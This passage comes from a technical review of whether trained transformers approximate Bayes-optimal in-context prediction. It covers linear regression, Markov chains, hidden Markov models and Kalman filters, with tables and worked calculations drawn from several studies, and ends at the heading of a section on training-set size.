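Garg and colleagues also tested their network, which had trained without noise, on prompts whose outputs had added noise of variance 1. With more than 20 examples in 20 dimensions, no weight vector fits such a prompt exactly, so it is impossible under the noiseless prior. The best method for these prompts would be ridge regression with a penalty of 1. The network instead tracked least squares except near 20 examples, where the error of both peaked. The expected excess error of least squares after k examples in d dimensions is d/(k − d − 1), which is 20 for 22 examples in 20 dimensions, no better than always predicting zero.

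Feder and Urbanke went further and calculated the mistake in advance. In their source that encodes two independent chains of 8 states each in 64 symbols, the code was the same throughout training. For the test, they scrambled the code with a random permutation that stayed fixed within a sequence. Read with the old code, the two halves of a symbol no longer move independently, so no source in the prior fits. Exact Bayes can only fit two separate chains, and its loss above that of an oracle approaches

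H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V).

Here U and V are the two halves of the current symbol, U′ and V′ are the halves of the next, and H is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty that remains. The expression measures the information that two separate chains cannot use. The table gives the results in bits for two kinds of source.

| Transition probabilities | Predicted limit | Exact Bayes after 1,024 symbols | Two-layer transformer after 1,024 symbols |
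|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over many symbols | 0.966 | 1.039 | 1.040 |
| Concentrated on a few symbols | 2.237 | 2.299 | 2.309 |

Exact Bayes is still slightly above its limit because it has not finished fitting the two chains. The transformer is within 0.01 bits of exact Bayes, while both are more than 2 bits worse than the oracle. The gap between the transformer and exact Bayes was larger early in the sequence. After 32 symbols from the concentrated source, it was 0.209 bits with two layers and 0.062 with four. The test does not cover very long sequences. In a sequence of 1,024, each of the 64 possible symbols occurs only about 16 times, so a network that gave up the two-chain assumption would probably have gained little by then.

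In another test, the source changed after 256 symbols, when one or both chains switched to a new transition matrix. Neither predictor was given any signal of the change. Exact Bayes assumes a constant source, so it keeps pooling old and new observations. For example, if a coin's bias is 0.8 for 256 tosses and 0.2 for the next 768, the Bayes predictor with a uniform prior gives about 0.35 after 1,024 tosses. This error shrinks as new observations outnumber old ones, unlike the error with the scrambled code.

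With two chains, the exact forecast is the product of two separate forecasts, so its KL divergence from the truth is the sum of two terms, and replacing both matrices must add twice as much loss as replacing one. After 1,024 symbols, one new matrix added 0.173 bits, so two should add 0.345 (doubled before rounding). The transformer's figure was 0.350. Feder and Urbanke note that any predictor that handles the chains separately and in the same way would show this doubling. More specific evidence for Bayesian prediction is that the transformer's loss followed the exact predictor's through the jump at the change and the slow recovery.

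In regression, a trained network can be more rigid than exact Bayes. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, trained models on 20-dimensional weight vectors that lay almost entirely in one fixed 5-dimensional subspace, then tested them on vectors from a subspace tilted by an angle θ. For a single attention layer without softmax, they prove that the excess error approaches 5 sin²θ, which is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°. The layer recovers only the weight vector's projection onto the training subspace, which is the closest task it trained on. A six-layer transformer reached the same error once prompts were long enough.

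Their training prior included a tiny variation, with variance 0.00001, in the other 15 directions, so every weight vector was possible. In their noiseless experiments, exact Bayes would recover any of them after 20 examples. But ignoring those directions adds only 0.00015 to a network's training error, so training barely penalized doing so. The network can therefore be unable in practice to solve tasks that are possible but very improbable under the prior.

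### Transformers that escape them

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* reports the opposite result. The experimenters trained 12 networks on weight vectors of length 1 in 10 dimensions, limiting each network to vectors within a fixed angle of one central direction, from 15° for the first network to 180° for the last in steps of 15°. They then tested each network on directions all over the sphere after 50 examples.

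Networks trained on cones narrower than about 120° did well inside the cone and worse outside it. Networks trained on cones of about 120° or wider had low error in every direction, including directly opposite the cone's centre. The nearest vector in a 120° cone is 60° away from that opposite direction, so a predictor confined to the cone would have a squared error of 2 − 2 cos 60° = 1 there.

The paper uses the nearest vector in the cone as its Bayes-optimal reference. The exact posterior mean lies inside the sphere because it averages over many vectors, but with 50 examples and little noise it nearly equals this reference. Even networks trained on a 45° cone outperformed the reference on tasks from the opposite side of the sphere, though they were far from solving them.

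Although every training vector had length 1, the cone networks also solved tasks with shorter weight vectors once the cone angle reached about 45°. The exact Bayesian predictor would converge to a vector of length 1 in the right direction, so its excess error for a true length of 0.5 would be 0.25, the same as in the example with two slopes.

The transition stayed near 120° for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers and for problems with as few as 3 dimensions, but it moved to about 135° when the outputs had noise of variance 0.25.

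Kwon and colleagues found similar generalization beyond the prior when they trained on two perpendicular 5-dimensional subspaces, with each weight vector in one or the other. Vectors between the two subspaces are impossible under an exact version of this prior. With slightly noisy outputs, the Bayes-optimal predictor would settle on the nearer subspace and, for a vector tilted 40° from it, keep an excess error of about 2.1. The single attention layer applies the same linear rule to every prompt, so the rule has to cover all 10 directions that the subspaces span, which makes it correct at every angle in between. The six-layer transformer also had an error near zero on long prompts. It could in principle have learned to pick a subspace, but this would have helped very little in training, because its prompts held 150 examples and least squares in the 10 spanned directions solves every noiseless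 training task after 10.

Nonlinear functions gave the same pattern. A transformer trained on multiples of three cosine waves, with one wave per prompt, also solved sums of the three, but another trained on a single wave did not.

Some predictions that appear to go beyond the training prior are what exact Bayesian inference under that prior would produce. Müller and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of straight lines and sine waves, then gave it examples from a sine wave on a gentle slope. The network predicted a sloped wave, but so did the exact posterior, because an average of lines and waves has that shape. The network's mistakes can also match those of the exact posterior. A network trained on sine waves of one frequency predicted a nearly flat line when the examples came from a wave of another frequency. The exact posterior did the same, because it was spread over many possible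 starting positions for the wave and averaged over them.

With more examples from the sloped wave, the network's predictions diverged from the posterior's. The posterior concentrated on functions that fit poorly, as it does for the coin, while the network kept predicting a sloped wave. Müller and colleagues call this divergence an approximation error, but the network's answer had the right shape. The prompt was no longer than those in training, so its length cannot explain the difference.

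### Prompts longer than in training

Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect of sequence length with hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random and emits a visible symbol at each step. The prompt began with the Markov model's probabilities, so the network had to track the state but not infer the probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues trained the network on 20-step sequences and measured the average difference between the entropy of its predictions and the exact value.

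| Steps | Full transformer, bits | No attention in the top two layers, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

Agarwal and colleagues see strong evidence of an algorithm that works at any position, because the full transformer's error rises smoothly with no jump at step 20. The error remains small compared with a feed-forward network's 0.4 bits, but it is about 170 times larger at 30 steps than at 20, and 380 times larger at 50. The transformer's update is therefore accurate well beyond its training length, but not exact. Results from the weakened transformer show that a good fit at the training length is weak evidence of a good fit on longer prompts.

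Cannella and colleagues show how prompt length affects a transformer that has no information about position and lets every count attend to every other. Attention takes weighted averages, so the output depends only on the proportions of the different values in the prompt, and repeating the whole prompt doesn't change it. If the network matches exact Bayes at its training length n, then on a longer prompt of length m it behaves as if each observation counted for only n/m of one. It raises the likelihood to the power n/m, which gives a *tempered posterior*.

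For example, a network of this type trained on 10 coin tosses with a uniform prior treats 24 heads in 40 tosses as 6 heads in 10, and predicts heads with probability 7/12, or 0.583. The exact probability is 25/42, or 0.595. Longer prompts still help because they give more accurate proportions, but the network's predictions never become more confident than 10 tosses allow. In the Poisson problem, the guaranteed excess error therefore stays near 1/n instead of falling to 1/m.

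Cannella and colleagues checked this with a prior simple enough for exact calculation. Across several training and test lengths, the network's output was closest to the tempered posterior with an exponent of about n/m. Their results do not carry over to transformers with positional encodings or causal attention, such as that of Garg and colleagues.

Tempering also limits the harm from a task that the prior rules out. If this type of network were trained on 10 tosses of coins with biases 0.3 and 0.6, it would still predict heads with probability 0.498 after 1,000 tosses of a fair coin with 500 heads, because it ignores the number of tosses. Exact Bayes would be almost certain that the coin's bias was 0.6. But ignoring the number of tosses can also make predictions worse on ordinary prompts. Müller and colleagues gave a similar network prompts that contained only heads, and its prediction stayed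 the same however many there were.

### Why some mistakes persist

Transformers kept the prior's assumption when the code or source changed, when noise appeared, and when the weights left a single subspace. They dropped it for wide cones and for vectors between two subspaces. The difference could come from a trade-off between how much the assumption lowered the training loss and how much harder it made the calculation. Wurgaft and colleagues proposed this trade-off for finite task lists, which are also priors that rule out most tasks.

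This explanation fits most of the cases. Two independent chains with 8 states have 112 free probabilities, while an arbitrary chain over 64 symbols has 4,032, so assuming independence helps a great deal in a sequence of 1,024 symbols. A single 5-dimensional subspace also makes the calculation easier, because the network can ignore 15 directions. Choosing between two subspaces makes the calculation harder and barely improves predictions on long prompts.

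In 10 dimensions, a 120° cone contains 94% of all directions. The Bayes predictor for the whole sphere therefore gives any prompt at least 0.94 times the probability that the cone's own Bayes predictor gives it, so ignoring the cone adds at most log(1/0.94), or 0.06 nats, to the log loss over the entire prompt. A 45° cone contains only 0.7% of directions, which raises the limit to 4.9 nats. The higher threshold with noisy outputs is also consistent with this, because a prior stays useful over more examples when they are noisy.

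The threshold stayed near 120° in 3 dimensions, but it should have moved to about 150° if it depended only on the gain in loss. A 120° cone contains 75% of directions in 3 dimensions, so ignoring it raises the loss by at most 0.29 nats. Either the difficulty of the calculation changes with the dimension in a way that happens to compensate, or the angle matters for some other reason. An experiment in 3 dimensions could separate these explanations, because the exact posterior for a cone is easy to compute numerically there. The experiment would vary the noise and the prompt length, calculate how much using the cone lowers the training loss in each condition, and check whether the threshold follows that number.

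## Markov chains, hidden Markov models and Kalman filters

In regression, every example is evidence about the same fixed weight vector, so shuffling the examples leaves the Bayes-optimal prediction unchanged. Sequences are harder because each symbol depends on what came before it, so the order matters. The quantity to infer may also change at every step. For example, a predictor that tracks an aircraft by radar must estimate the aircraft's current position, so old readings are less useful than recent ones, to a degree that depends on how the aircraft moves.

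Researchers have tested transformers on three main kinds of sequence source. Each has a *system* of probabilities or matrices that stays fixed throughout a sequence and a state that changes from step to step.

| Source | State | Exact forecast if the system is known | Exact forecast if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | The current symbol, which is visible | The current symbol's row of the transition matrix | A count formula, for some priors |
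| Hidden Markov model | Hidden, one of a few values | Forward recursion | Average over all systems |
| Linear dynamical system | Hidden, a vector of numbers | Kalman filter | Average over all systems |

A *filter* updates an estimate of the system's state after every observation. The standard filters take the system's parameters as inputs, so they are oracles when a network has to infer those parameters from the prompt. In that case, the Bayes-optimal predictor averages over all systems in the prior. A standard filter is the right reference only if the network has the same information, either because the prompt contains the parameters or because every training sequence came from the same system.

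### Markov chains and the add-one rule

The transition matrix of a Markov chain over k symbols has one row per symbol, which contains the probabilities of the next symbol. Suppose the prior draws each row independently and uniformly from all probability vectors. If symbol j has followed the current symbol cⱼ times, out of N transitions in total, the posterior density of the current row p is proportional to

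p₁^c₁ · p₂^c₂ · … · pₖ^cₖ.

The integral of this product over all probability vectors is proportional to c₁! · c₂! · … · cₖ! / (N + k − 1)!. The forecast for symbol j is the posterior mean of pⱼ, which is the same integral with one more factor pⱼ, divided by the original. Almost everything cancels and leaves

(cⱼ + 1)/(N + k).

This is the *add-one rule*. After the prompt A B A C A B A over three symbols, B has followed A twice and C once, so the forecast is 3/6 for B, 2/6 for C and 1/6 for A. Transitions out of B and C don't affect the forecast.

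Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on chains with two or three symbols and drew a new transition matrix for every sequence. They drew the first symbol from the chain's long-run distribution, so that symbol is evidence about the matrix and the add-one rule is not quite exact. With two symbols, the exact probability that the second symbol repeats the first is 1 − (4/3)(1 − ln 2), or about 0.59, while the add-one rule gives 0.5. The rule's expected log loss on that prediction is about 0.024 bits above the optimum, and the difference becomes negligible as the context grows.

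Attention-only transformers with two layers came close to the Bayes-optimal loss, while those with one layer did not. During training, the two-layer networks first predicted all symbols with equal probability, then used the frequency of each symbol in the prompt, and finally switched quite suddenly to transition counts.

The attention patterns of the trained networks match a simple construction. In the first layer, each position picks up the symbol before it. In the second, the last position attends to every position whose preceding symbol matches its own, and averages the symbols there. In the prompt A B A C A B A, the final A attends to B, C and B, which gives frequencies of 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 0 for A. This average is the same for one transition as for a hundred identical ones, so it cannot supply the smoothing that the add-one rule requires. The construction therefore reaches the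 exact answer only for long prompts. Feder and Urbanke suggest that a network could recover the count N from the attention that remains on a token at the start of the sequence, and that feed-forward layers could then learn the add-one map.

Edelman and colleagues also found evidence that the intermediate solution slows learning. Networks trained on chains whose symbol frequencies don't help predict the next symbol learned much faster, even when tested on the original chains. In a harder version where each symbol depends on the previous two, networks with three attention heads per layer got close to the Bayes-optimal loss in four stages, while those with one head did no better than a predictor that uses only the previous symbol.

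*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes this study for assuming unlimited data and not testing the model's robustness to changes in the prior. The second criticism is slightly too strong, because the faster-learning networks were trained on a different prior from the one used in the test.

### When one context informs another

When the rows of a Markov chain's transition matrix are independent, seeing what follows A doesn't help predict what follows B. Feder and Urbanke built sources in which it does help, to measure whether a transformer learns what its training sequences have in common.

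| Source | Common to all sequences | New in each sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | The prior on the bias | The bias |
| Two chains, known code | The code that turns two 8-valued states into one of 64 symbols | Both transition matrices |
| Two chains, hidden code | The sizes of the two chains, 2 and 8 states | The code and both matrices |
| Uniform base | Rows favour no symbols in common | All 64 rows |
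| Shared base | Rows share a preference for some symbols | Which symbols, how strongly, and all 64 rows |

For most of these sources, each row is the entry-by-entry product of L probability vectors drawn independently and uniformly at random, rescaled to sum to one. With L = 0 the row is uniform, with L = 1 it follows the prior behind the add-one rule, and larger values of L concentrate the probability on a few symbols. In the shared-base source, every row is also multiplied by the same preference vector before rescaling.

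One network was trained on coins with a prior on biases 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins with a uniform prior on the bias. On the same sequences from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the exact predictors for the two priors was 2.290 bits. Both figures have a standard error of 0.015.

A short calculation explains the size of the difference. A Bayesian predictor that must find out which of two equally likely coins produced a long sequence has a total log loss log₂ 2 = 1 bit higher than an oracle that knows the coin's bias. Under the uniform prior, learning a bias of 0.2 adds about 3.28 bits over 257 tosses, which is 2.28 bits more. The networks therefore make full use of their priors. On sequences from its own prior, each network's total gap to Bayes over the 256 predictions was below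 0.002 bits.

**Known code.** Feder and Urbanke measured how long the prompt must be before a predictor's expected loss comes within a given distance of the oracle's. With L = 4 for both chains, the Bayes-optimal predictor and a two-layer transformer both came within 0.5 bits at 91 tokens and within 0.1 bits at 725. The two needed the same prompt length in six of twelve such comparisons. In the other six, the transformer needed the next length on the test grid, a little under 20% longer. Each difference is within the uncertainty, but all six are in the same direction, which suggests that the transformer lags slightly.

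**Hidden code.** The network must work out which of the 16 symbols share a state of the small chain or of the large one. There are 259,459,200 possible codes, not counting renamings of the states, and the exact predictor averages over all of them. Finding the code helps because the two transition matrices have only 2 + 56 = 58 free probabilities, while an arbitrary chain over 16 symbols has 240.

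The next table gives the expected loss above the oracle's after 1,024 tokens.

| Predictor | Loss above the oracle, in bits |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, knows the code but not the matrices | 0.0373 |
| Bayes-optimal, knows neither | 0.0378 |
| Eight-layer transformer, two training runs | 0.0402 and 0.0397 |
| Bayesian, treats the 16 symbols as one ordinary chain | 0.124 |

By this point the code is almost certain, so knowing it in advance hardly helps. The exact predictor's loss from not knowing the code came earlier and totaled 27.5 bits over the whole sequence, close to the maximum of log₂ 259,459,200 = 27.95. The transformers lost a further 8.5 to 9.6 bits in total, and their gap to the exact predictor was about ten times larger after 256 tokens than after 1,024. Smaller networks did worse, and those with two layers ended at 0.120 to 0.143 bits, close to the predictor that ignores the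 code.

When the current symbol has not occurred before, its row has no counts. The best forecast is then nearly uniform in the uniform-base source, but in the shared-base source the earlier symbols reveal the common preference. For example, with two symbols, a preference of 0.8 to 0.2 and L = 1, the average row assigns 0.72 to the favoured symbol. Feder and Urbanke describe the exact forecast here as the posterior mean of the preference, which is correct only for L = 0, because the random factors in each row otherwise flatten the average.

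After 64 tokens with L = 1, the exact predictor's loss on such symbols was 0.799 bits below that of a uniform forecast, and the eight-layer transformer's was 0.793 bits below. The transformer learned to do more than repeat frequent symbols. With L = 8, its loss was 0.012 bits above the exact predictor's, while the loss of a predictor based on symbol frequencies was 0.211 bits above. In the uniform-base source, where symbol frequencies are misleading, the transformer's loss differed from that of a uniform forecast by less than 0.0005 bits.

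When a symbol recurs, a predictor can copy by raising the probability of whatever followed that symbol last time. In the shared-base source with L = 0, all rows are identical, so the order of the symbols doesn't help prediction. A predictor that does not know L still has to allow for the possibility that order matters, so it predicts slightly worse than one that knows L = 0. With larger L, copying improves prediction once the prompt is long enough.

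To measure how much symbol order helps transformers, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer networks, one on ordinary sequences and one on shuffled sequences, from which it could learn only symbol frequencies. They subtracted the first network's loss from the second's and compared the result with the same difference between the exact predictor and a Bayesian predictor that ignores order. With L = 0, both differences were negative at every prompt length they measured, and with L = 2 and L = 3 both became positive. With L = 3 after 64 tokens, using order reduced the loss by 0.263 bits for the transformers and 0.262 bits for the exact predictor. The standard errors are about 0.03 bits, so the test establishes agreement to within roughly 10%, and the closer match is luck. Errors common to both networks also cancel when their losses are subtracted.

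### Hidden states and the loss at each position

A predictor for a hidden Markov model sees only the emitted symbols, so it needs a *belief*, the probability b(s) of each hidden state s given the symbols so far. When a new symbol o appears, the belief changes to

new b(s′) ∝ Σ b(s) · P(s′, o | s), summed over the old states s.

This is the *forward recursion*. Each step multiplies the old belief by the probability of moving to s′ while emitting o, and then rescales.

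A simple hidden Markov source has two states, A and B. From A, it emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. From B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. Any two 0s therefore have an even number of 1s between them. In the long run the source is in A two thirds of the time, so the Bayes-optimal predictor starts with a belief of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the first symbol is 1, the source either moved from A to B, with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, or from B to A, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The belief becomes 1/2 for each state, and the probability that the next symbol is 0 is 1/4. A second 1 returns the belief to 2/3 and 1/3. Only A emits 0, and it stays in A when it does, so the first 0 shows that the source is in A. After that, each symbol determines the next state.

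The lowest possible expected loss at each position is the entropy of that symbol given everything before it. For this source the values, in bits, are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | 0.918 | 0.874 | 0.792 | 0.770 | 0.730 | 0.667 |

The excess over the limit halves every two positions, at the same rate as the probability that no 0 has appeared yet.

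Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, calculated such curves for a range of sources, including one with this even-run rule, and then trained transformers on them. During training, the networks' loss at each position approached the calculated curve. The gap between a network's loss and the curve is an average KL divergence, so a network whose loss reaches the curve at some position must make the Bayes-optimal forecasts there. The shape of the curve depends only on the source. If the only constraint is that two 1s never occur in a row, the loss reaches its limit after one symbol, whereas for independent tosses of one coin it never falls.

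Most of these networks learned a single system and had to infer only its state. In another experiment, Riechers and colleagues drew each sequence from one of N coins with evenly spaced biases, so the system was unknown too. For large N, the average excess loss after ℓ tosses approaches 1/(2ℓ) nats. The total excess loss from learning one unknown bias is about ½ ln ℓ nats, which grows at a rate of 1/(2ℓ) per toss. On a fair coin, the loss of both the network and the exact predictor at first rises with prompt length, because the first few tosses make a biased coin seem more likely.

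### Hidden Markov models with the parameters in the prompt

If the transition and emission probabilities are also unknown, the exact forecast has to account for every path through the hidden states. With 5 states and 20 steps, there are 5²⁰ paths, or about 95 trillion. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by writing the probabilities into the prompt. A ten-token header encodes the matrices of a new model with 5 states and 5 symbols, and the 20 observations follow. The forward recursion is then the Bayes-optimal predictor rather than an oracle, because the transformer has the same information as the recursion.

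A network with 9 layers and 2.68 million parameters matched the recursion with an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats. Agarwal and colleagues also report a total variation distance of 0.018, which is too large for that divergence, as in their shuffled-symbol task. A missing factor of one half does not explain the mismatch here, because the divergence would still have to be at least 0.00016 nats. The match is very close on either measure, but the exact error is uncertain.

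Renaming the hidden states changes the numbers in the header but not the process it describes. Agarwal and colleagues permuted the states and found that the error on each sequence barely changed. This rules out a network that attaches special meaning to a particular state, such as state 3. The main evidence for the recursion itself is how closely the network's forecasts match the Bayes-optimal ones.

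The result also depends on the training set-up. In a comparison of architectures, a transformer almost the same size as the network tuned for the task had an average entropy error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the tuned network's error. Mamba, a recurrent design whose input determines what it keeps in memory, had a lower error than this transformer, 0.024 bits. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, had an error of 0.41 bits, no better than a feed-forward network.

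### Transformers that fail on one fixed model

*On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) reports the opposite ranking. A one-layer recurrent network trained faster than transformers with 1 to 7 layers on every source and ended at least as accurate. The tasks differed, however. Hu and colleagues trained each network on 5 million sequences from one fixed model, so a recurrent network could store the transition probabilities in its weights and apply the same update at each step. In the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, each sequence had a different matrix, which the network had to read from the header and then apply.

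Transformers needed only a few layers to handle random hidden Markov models at any sequence length, because the belief about the hidden state depends mostly on the last few symbols. They had more difficulty with sources in which early symbols continue to affect the current state. In one such source, each symbol moves the hidden state along that symbol's own cycle through all the states, so the current state depends on every move since the start. Transformers learned to track this state when the training data included the true belief at each step, and the length over which they could track it roughly doubled with each added layer.

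Hu and colleagues then removed the labels. Instead, at each step, the source had a small probability of emitting a marker followed by its current state. Predicting that state requires combining all the moves since it was last revealed. The recurrent network learned to do this, but none of the transformers did, even on short sequences. The difficulty seems to lie in learning the solution rather than representing it, since transformers could track the same kind of motion when given labels at every step. Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to long dependencies combined with rare evidence about the hidden state. Feeding a shallow transformer's output back as input every few steps helped on the labelled tasks, but this requires informative intermediate outputs, which this source doesn't provide.

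This is a large gap to Bayes on fresh data from the training distribution. It is a problem for the approximation view unless larger networks or longer training would close it, and experiments with at most seven layers can't show whether they would.

### Linear dynamical systems

In a linear dynamical system, the hidden state is a vector that changes by a matrix F plus random noise, and each observation is a linear function of the state plus more noise:

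xₜ₊₁ = F xₜ + noise with covariance Q,
yₜ = hₜᵀ xₜ + noise with variance σ².

When all the noise is Gaussian, the belief about the state is Gaussian too, and the *Kalman filter* computes its mean m and variance V exactly. In one dimension, each step first moves the belief forward and then corrects it:

m⁻ = F m, V⁻ = F² V + Q,
K = V⁻h / (h² V⁻ + σ²),
m = m⁻ + K (y − h m⁻), V = (1 − K h) V⁻.

The *gain* K determines how far the new observation moves the estimate. With F = 1 and Q = 0, the state never changes, and the filter performs ridge regression one example at a time. On the earlier two-example ridge prompt, it gives the same posterior means, 0.96 and then 0.914. If the weight takes a random step of variance 0.2 between the examples, the second gain rises from 0.38 to 0.43, because the first example is now less reliable evidence about the current weight.

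When F is unknown, Bayes-optimal prediction requires more than one Kalman filter. Suppose F is either 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, h = 1, Q = 0.36, σ² = 1, and the state starts with mean 0 and variance 1. The first two observations are 2 and 1.

| Predictor | Forecast of the second observation | Forecast of the third |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter with F = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Kalman filter with F = −0.8 | −0.80 | 0.06 |
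| Bayes-optimal, F unknown | 0 | 0.52 |

The Bayes-optimal predictor runs both filters and weights them by how well they have predicted so far. The second observation raises the probability of F = 0.8 from 0.50 to 0.72. If 0.8 is the true value, the first filter is an oracle, and even a network that matched the Bayes-optimal predictor would do worse than that filter on these forecasts.

In *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023), Goel and Bartlett set the weights of a one-layer transformer by hand for a single known system. The layer receives its own last H state estimates along with the observations. It applies one Kalman step to each estimate-observation pair and averages the results, giving less weight to pairs farther from the newest pair, at a rate set by β. For any tolerance, a large enough β keeps the estimates within that tolerance of the Kalman filter's at all times.

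The bound requires a very large β, about 740,000 for a one-dimensional system in which errors halve at each step, with H = 10 and a tolerance of 0.01. An older result only 0.01 away from the newest then gets about 10⁻³² times the newest result's weight. Attention therefore does little except select the newest Kalman step, which Goel and Bartlett build into the fixed matrices. With H = 1 the construction is the Kalman filter itself. The theorem shows that a filter built with softmax attention can stay accurate over unlimited time. Goel and Bartlett explicitly leave the question of what training finds for later work.

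Hu and colleagues trained transformers on a single system, with random rotations as the state and observation matrices and noise of variance 1 in both the state and the observations. The Kalman gain settles at 0.618, so the influence of an observation is multiplied by 0.382 at each step and falls below 1% after five steps. A few transformer layers were enough at any sequence length, as expected when a short window of observations contains nearly all the information.

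Akram and Vikalo (*Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, 2024) trained transformers on sequences that each came from a new system. The prompt begins with the transition matrix F, the process noise covariance Q and the observation noise variance σ². Vectors hₜ and outputs yₜ then alternate, and the network predicts each output. This is linear regression with weights that change over time, where hₜ is the input and the state contains the weights. Because each output is a single number, the matrix inversion in the Kalman filter becomes a division, and Akram and Vikalo show how attention heads could carry out every step of the filter.

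When the prompt included the system's parameters, the larger networks' predictions closely matched the Kalman filter's on linear systems with Gaussian noise. This comparison is fair because the filter and the network have the same information. Small networks with short prompts behaved more like gradient descent, ridge regression or least squares, which treat the state as constant. Akyürek and colleagues had found a similar progression in ordinary regression, where small networks resembled a single step of gradient descent.

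Akram and Vikalo then left the matrix F out of the prompt. The network's accuracy fell only moderately and approached that of the dual Kalman filter, which estimates the state and the unknown parameters with two linked filters. They take this as evidence that the network infers F. The result is encouraging, but it does not measure the gap between the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable without F, so comparing the network with a Kalman filter that knows F overstates how far the network is from optimal. The dual filter is an approximation, so a network could match it and still be much less accurate than the exact Bayesian average over systems. The same problem applies to their tests on nonlinear systems, where the network's accuracy was comparable to that of the extended Kalman filter and the particle filter, which are also approximate.

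If the prior contains a limited number of systems, the Bayes-optimal predictor can be computed exactly even when the matrix F is withheld. With 1,000 possible matrices, it runs 1,000 Kalman filters in parallel and weights their forecasts by past accuracy, as in the example with two. A network trained on such a list might again memorize it, but comparing its forecast with the exact one on each prompt would separate the network's own error from the unavoidable error due to not knowing F.

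## How size, depth and training set the gap to Bayes

Hu and colleagues left open whether a larger transformer would have learned to track the rarely revealed hidden state in their task. Questions like this test the approximation view, which predicts that the gap to Bayes shrinks towards zero as networks grow and train for longer. The gap should level off if a network runs some other algorithm.

Even when every training sequence has a new task, a network can fall short of the Bayes-optimal predictor because it is too small, was trained on too few sequences or ended training with poor weights. More or better training can remove the gap unless the network is too small.

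### From one gradient step to least squares

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on noiseless linear regression and chose the best width and number of attention heads for each depth. They compared the networks' predictions with those of standard methods on prompts with fewer examples than dimensions.

| Layers | Closest standard method |
|---|---|
| 1 | One step of gradient descent, though the fit is poor |
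| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

Least squares is Bayes-optimal here, so the networks with 2 to 4 layers err by behaving as if large weights were penalized.

A single algorithm that runs for more steps in deeper networks would also produce what look like three algorithms in the table. For example, take gradient descent on the squared error, starting from zero weights with step size η. In a direction where the inputs have singular value s, k steps recover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵏ of the least-squares solution, while ridge regression with penalty λ recovers s²/(s² + λ). With s² = 5 and η = 0.1, one, two and three steps recover 50%, 75% and 87.5%, which ridge regression matches with penalties of 5, 1.67 and 0.71. After ten steps the matching penalty is 0.005, which is practically least squares. The resemblance to ridge regression is only approximate because the matching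 penalty differs between directions. With s² = 1, three steps recover 27%, which corresponds to a penalty of 2.7 instead of 0.71.

Akyürek's comparison included one step of gradient descent on all the examples and one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which takes a step for each example in turn. It did not include several steps on all the examples, so it can't distinguish a change of algorithm from more steps of the same one. The second explanation is plausible because each layer in Kang and colleagues' construction removes part of the remaining error.

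Width had a similar effect. Akyürek and colleagues report that networks came close to ridge-like solutions once their width reached 16 for 8-dimensional problems and 32 for 16-dimensional problems. Their hand-built version of ridge regression needs a width that grows with the square of the dimension, so trained networks seem to use their width more efficiently. The smallest width they searched was 16, so the width required in 8 dimensions may be lower.

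### The best that one step can do

Panwar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that a small network can compute, but their support for this is only indirect. Gradient descent reaches the optimum of convex problems such as least squares if it runs for enough steps, and Akyürek's networks came closer to the Bayes-optimal predictor as they grew. They also cite work in which the predictions of ordinary neural networks trained by gradient descent correlated well with those of a Bayesian predictor. That work is about fitting a network's weights to one data set, so it is weak evidence about what a transformer with fixed weights computes from a prompt.

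For one very small network, the best approximation can be worked out exactly. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, study a single attention layer without softmax, restricted so that after k examples it estimates the weights as

ŵ = Γ Xᵀy / k.

This is one step of gradient descent from zero, with a trained matrix Γ in place of the step size. For standard normal inputs in d dimensions, prior variance 1 and noise variance σ², their formula for the best Γ gives

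ŵ = Xᵀy / (k + d + 1 + σ²).

Without noise, the remaining squared error is (d + 1)/(k + d + 1), on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The next table compares this error with the Bayes-optimal error in 8 dimensions.

| Examples | Best single step | Bayes-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.18 | 0 |

Training can't close this gap. But gradient descent is the best approximation here only because the layer can't compute anything else, so the example doesn't test Panwar's hypothesis. A test would need a small network that can compute other functions, such as one softmax layer followed by a feed-forward network, and a search for weights that beat gradient descent.

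Wu and colleagues also prove, more favourably, that the single step's excess error is of the same order as that of ridge regression, the Bayes-optimal predictor, when test prompts are about as long as training prompts. The proof assumes that the signal variance is at most about as large as the noise variance. For example, with 8 dimensions, 8 examples and both variances equal to 1, the single step leaves 68% of the signal variance unexplained and ridge regression about 62%, so further steps can reduce the error only slightly. Without noise, the figures are 53% and zero, which is why low-noise experiments need deeper networks.

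The matrix Γ is also tuned to the training length. When the variances of the input coordinates fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the single step's excess error in theory exceeds ridge regression's by a factor that grows as the square root of training length divided by test length. Prompts a quarter as long as those in training would therefore roughly double this factor.

### How many training prompts are enough

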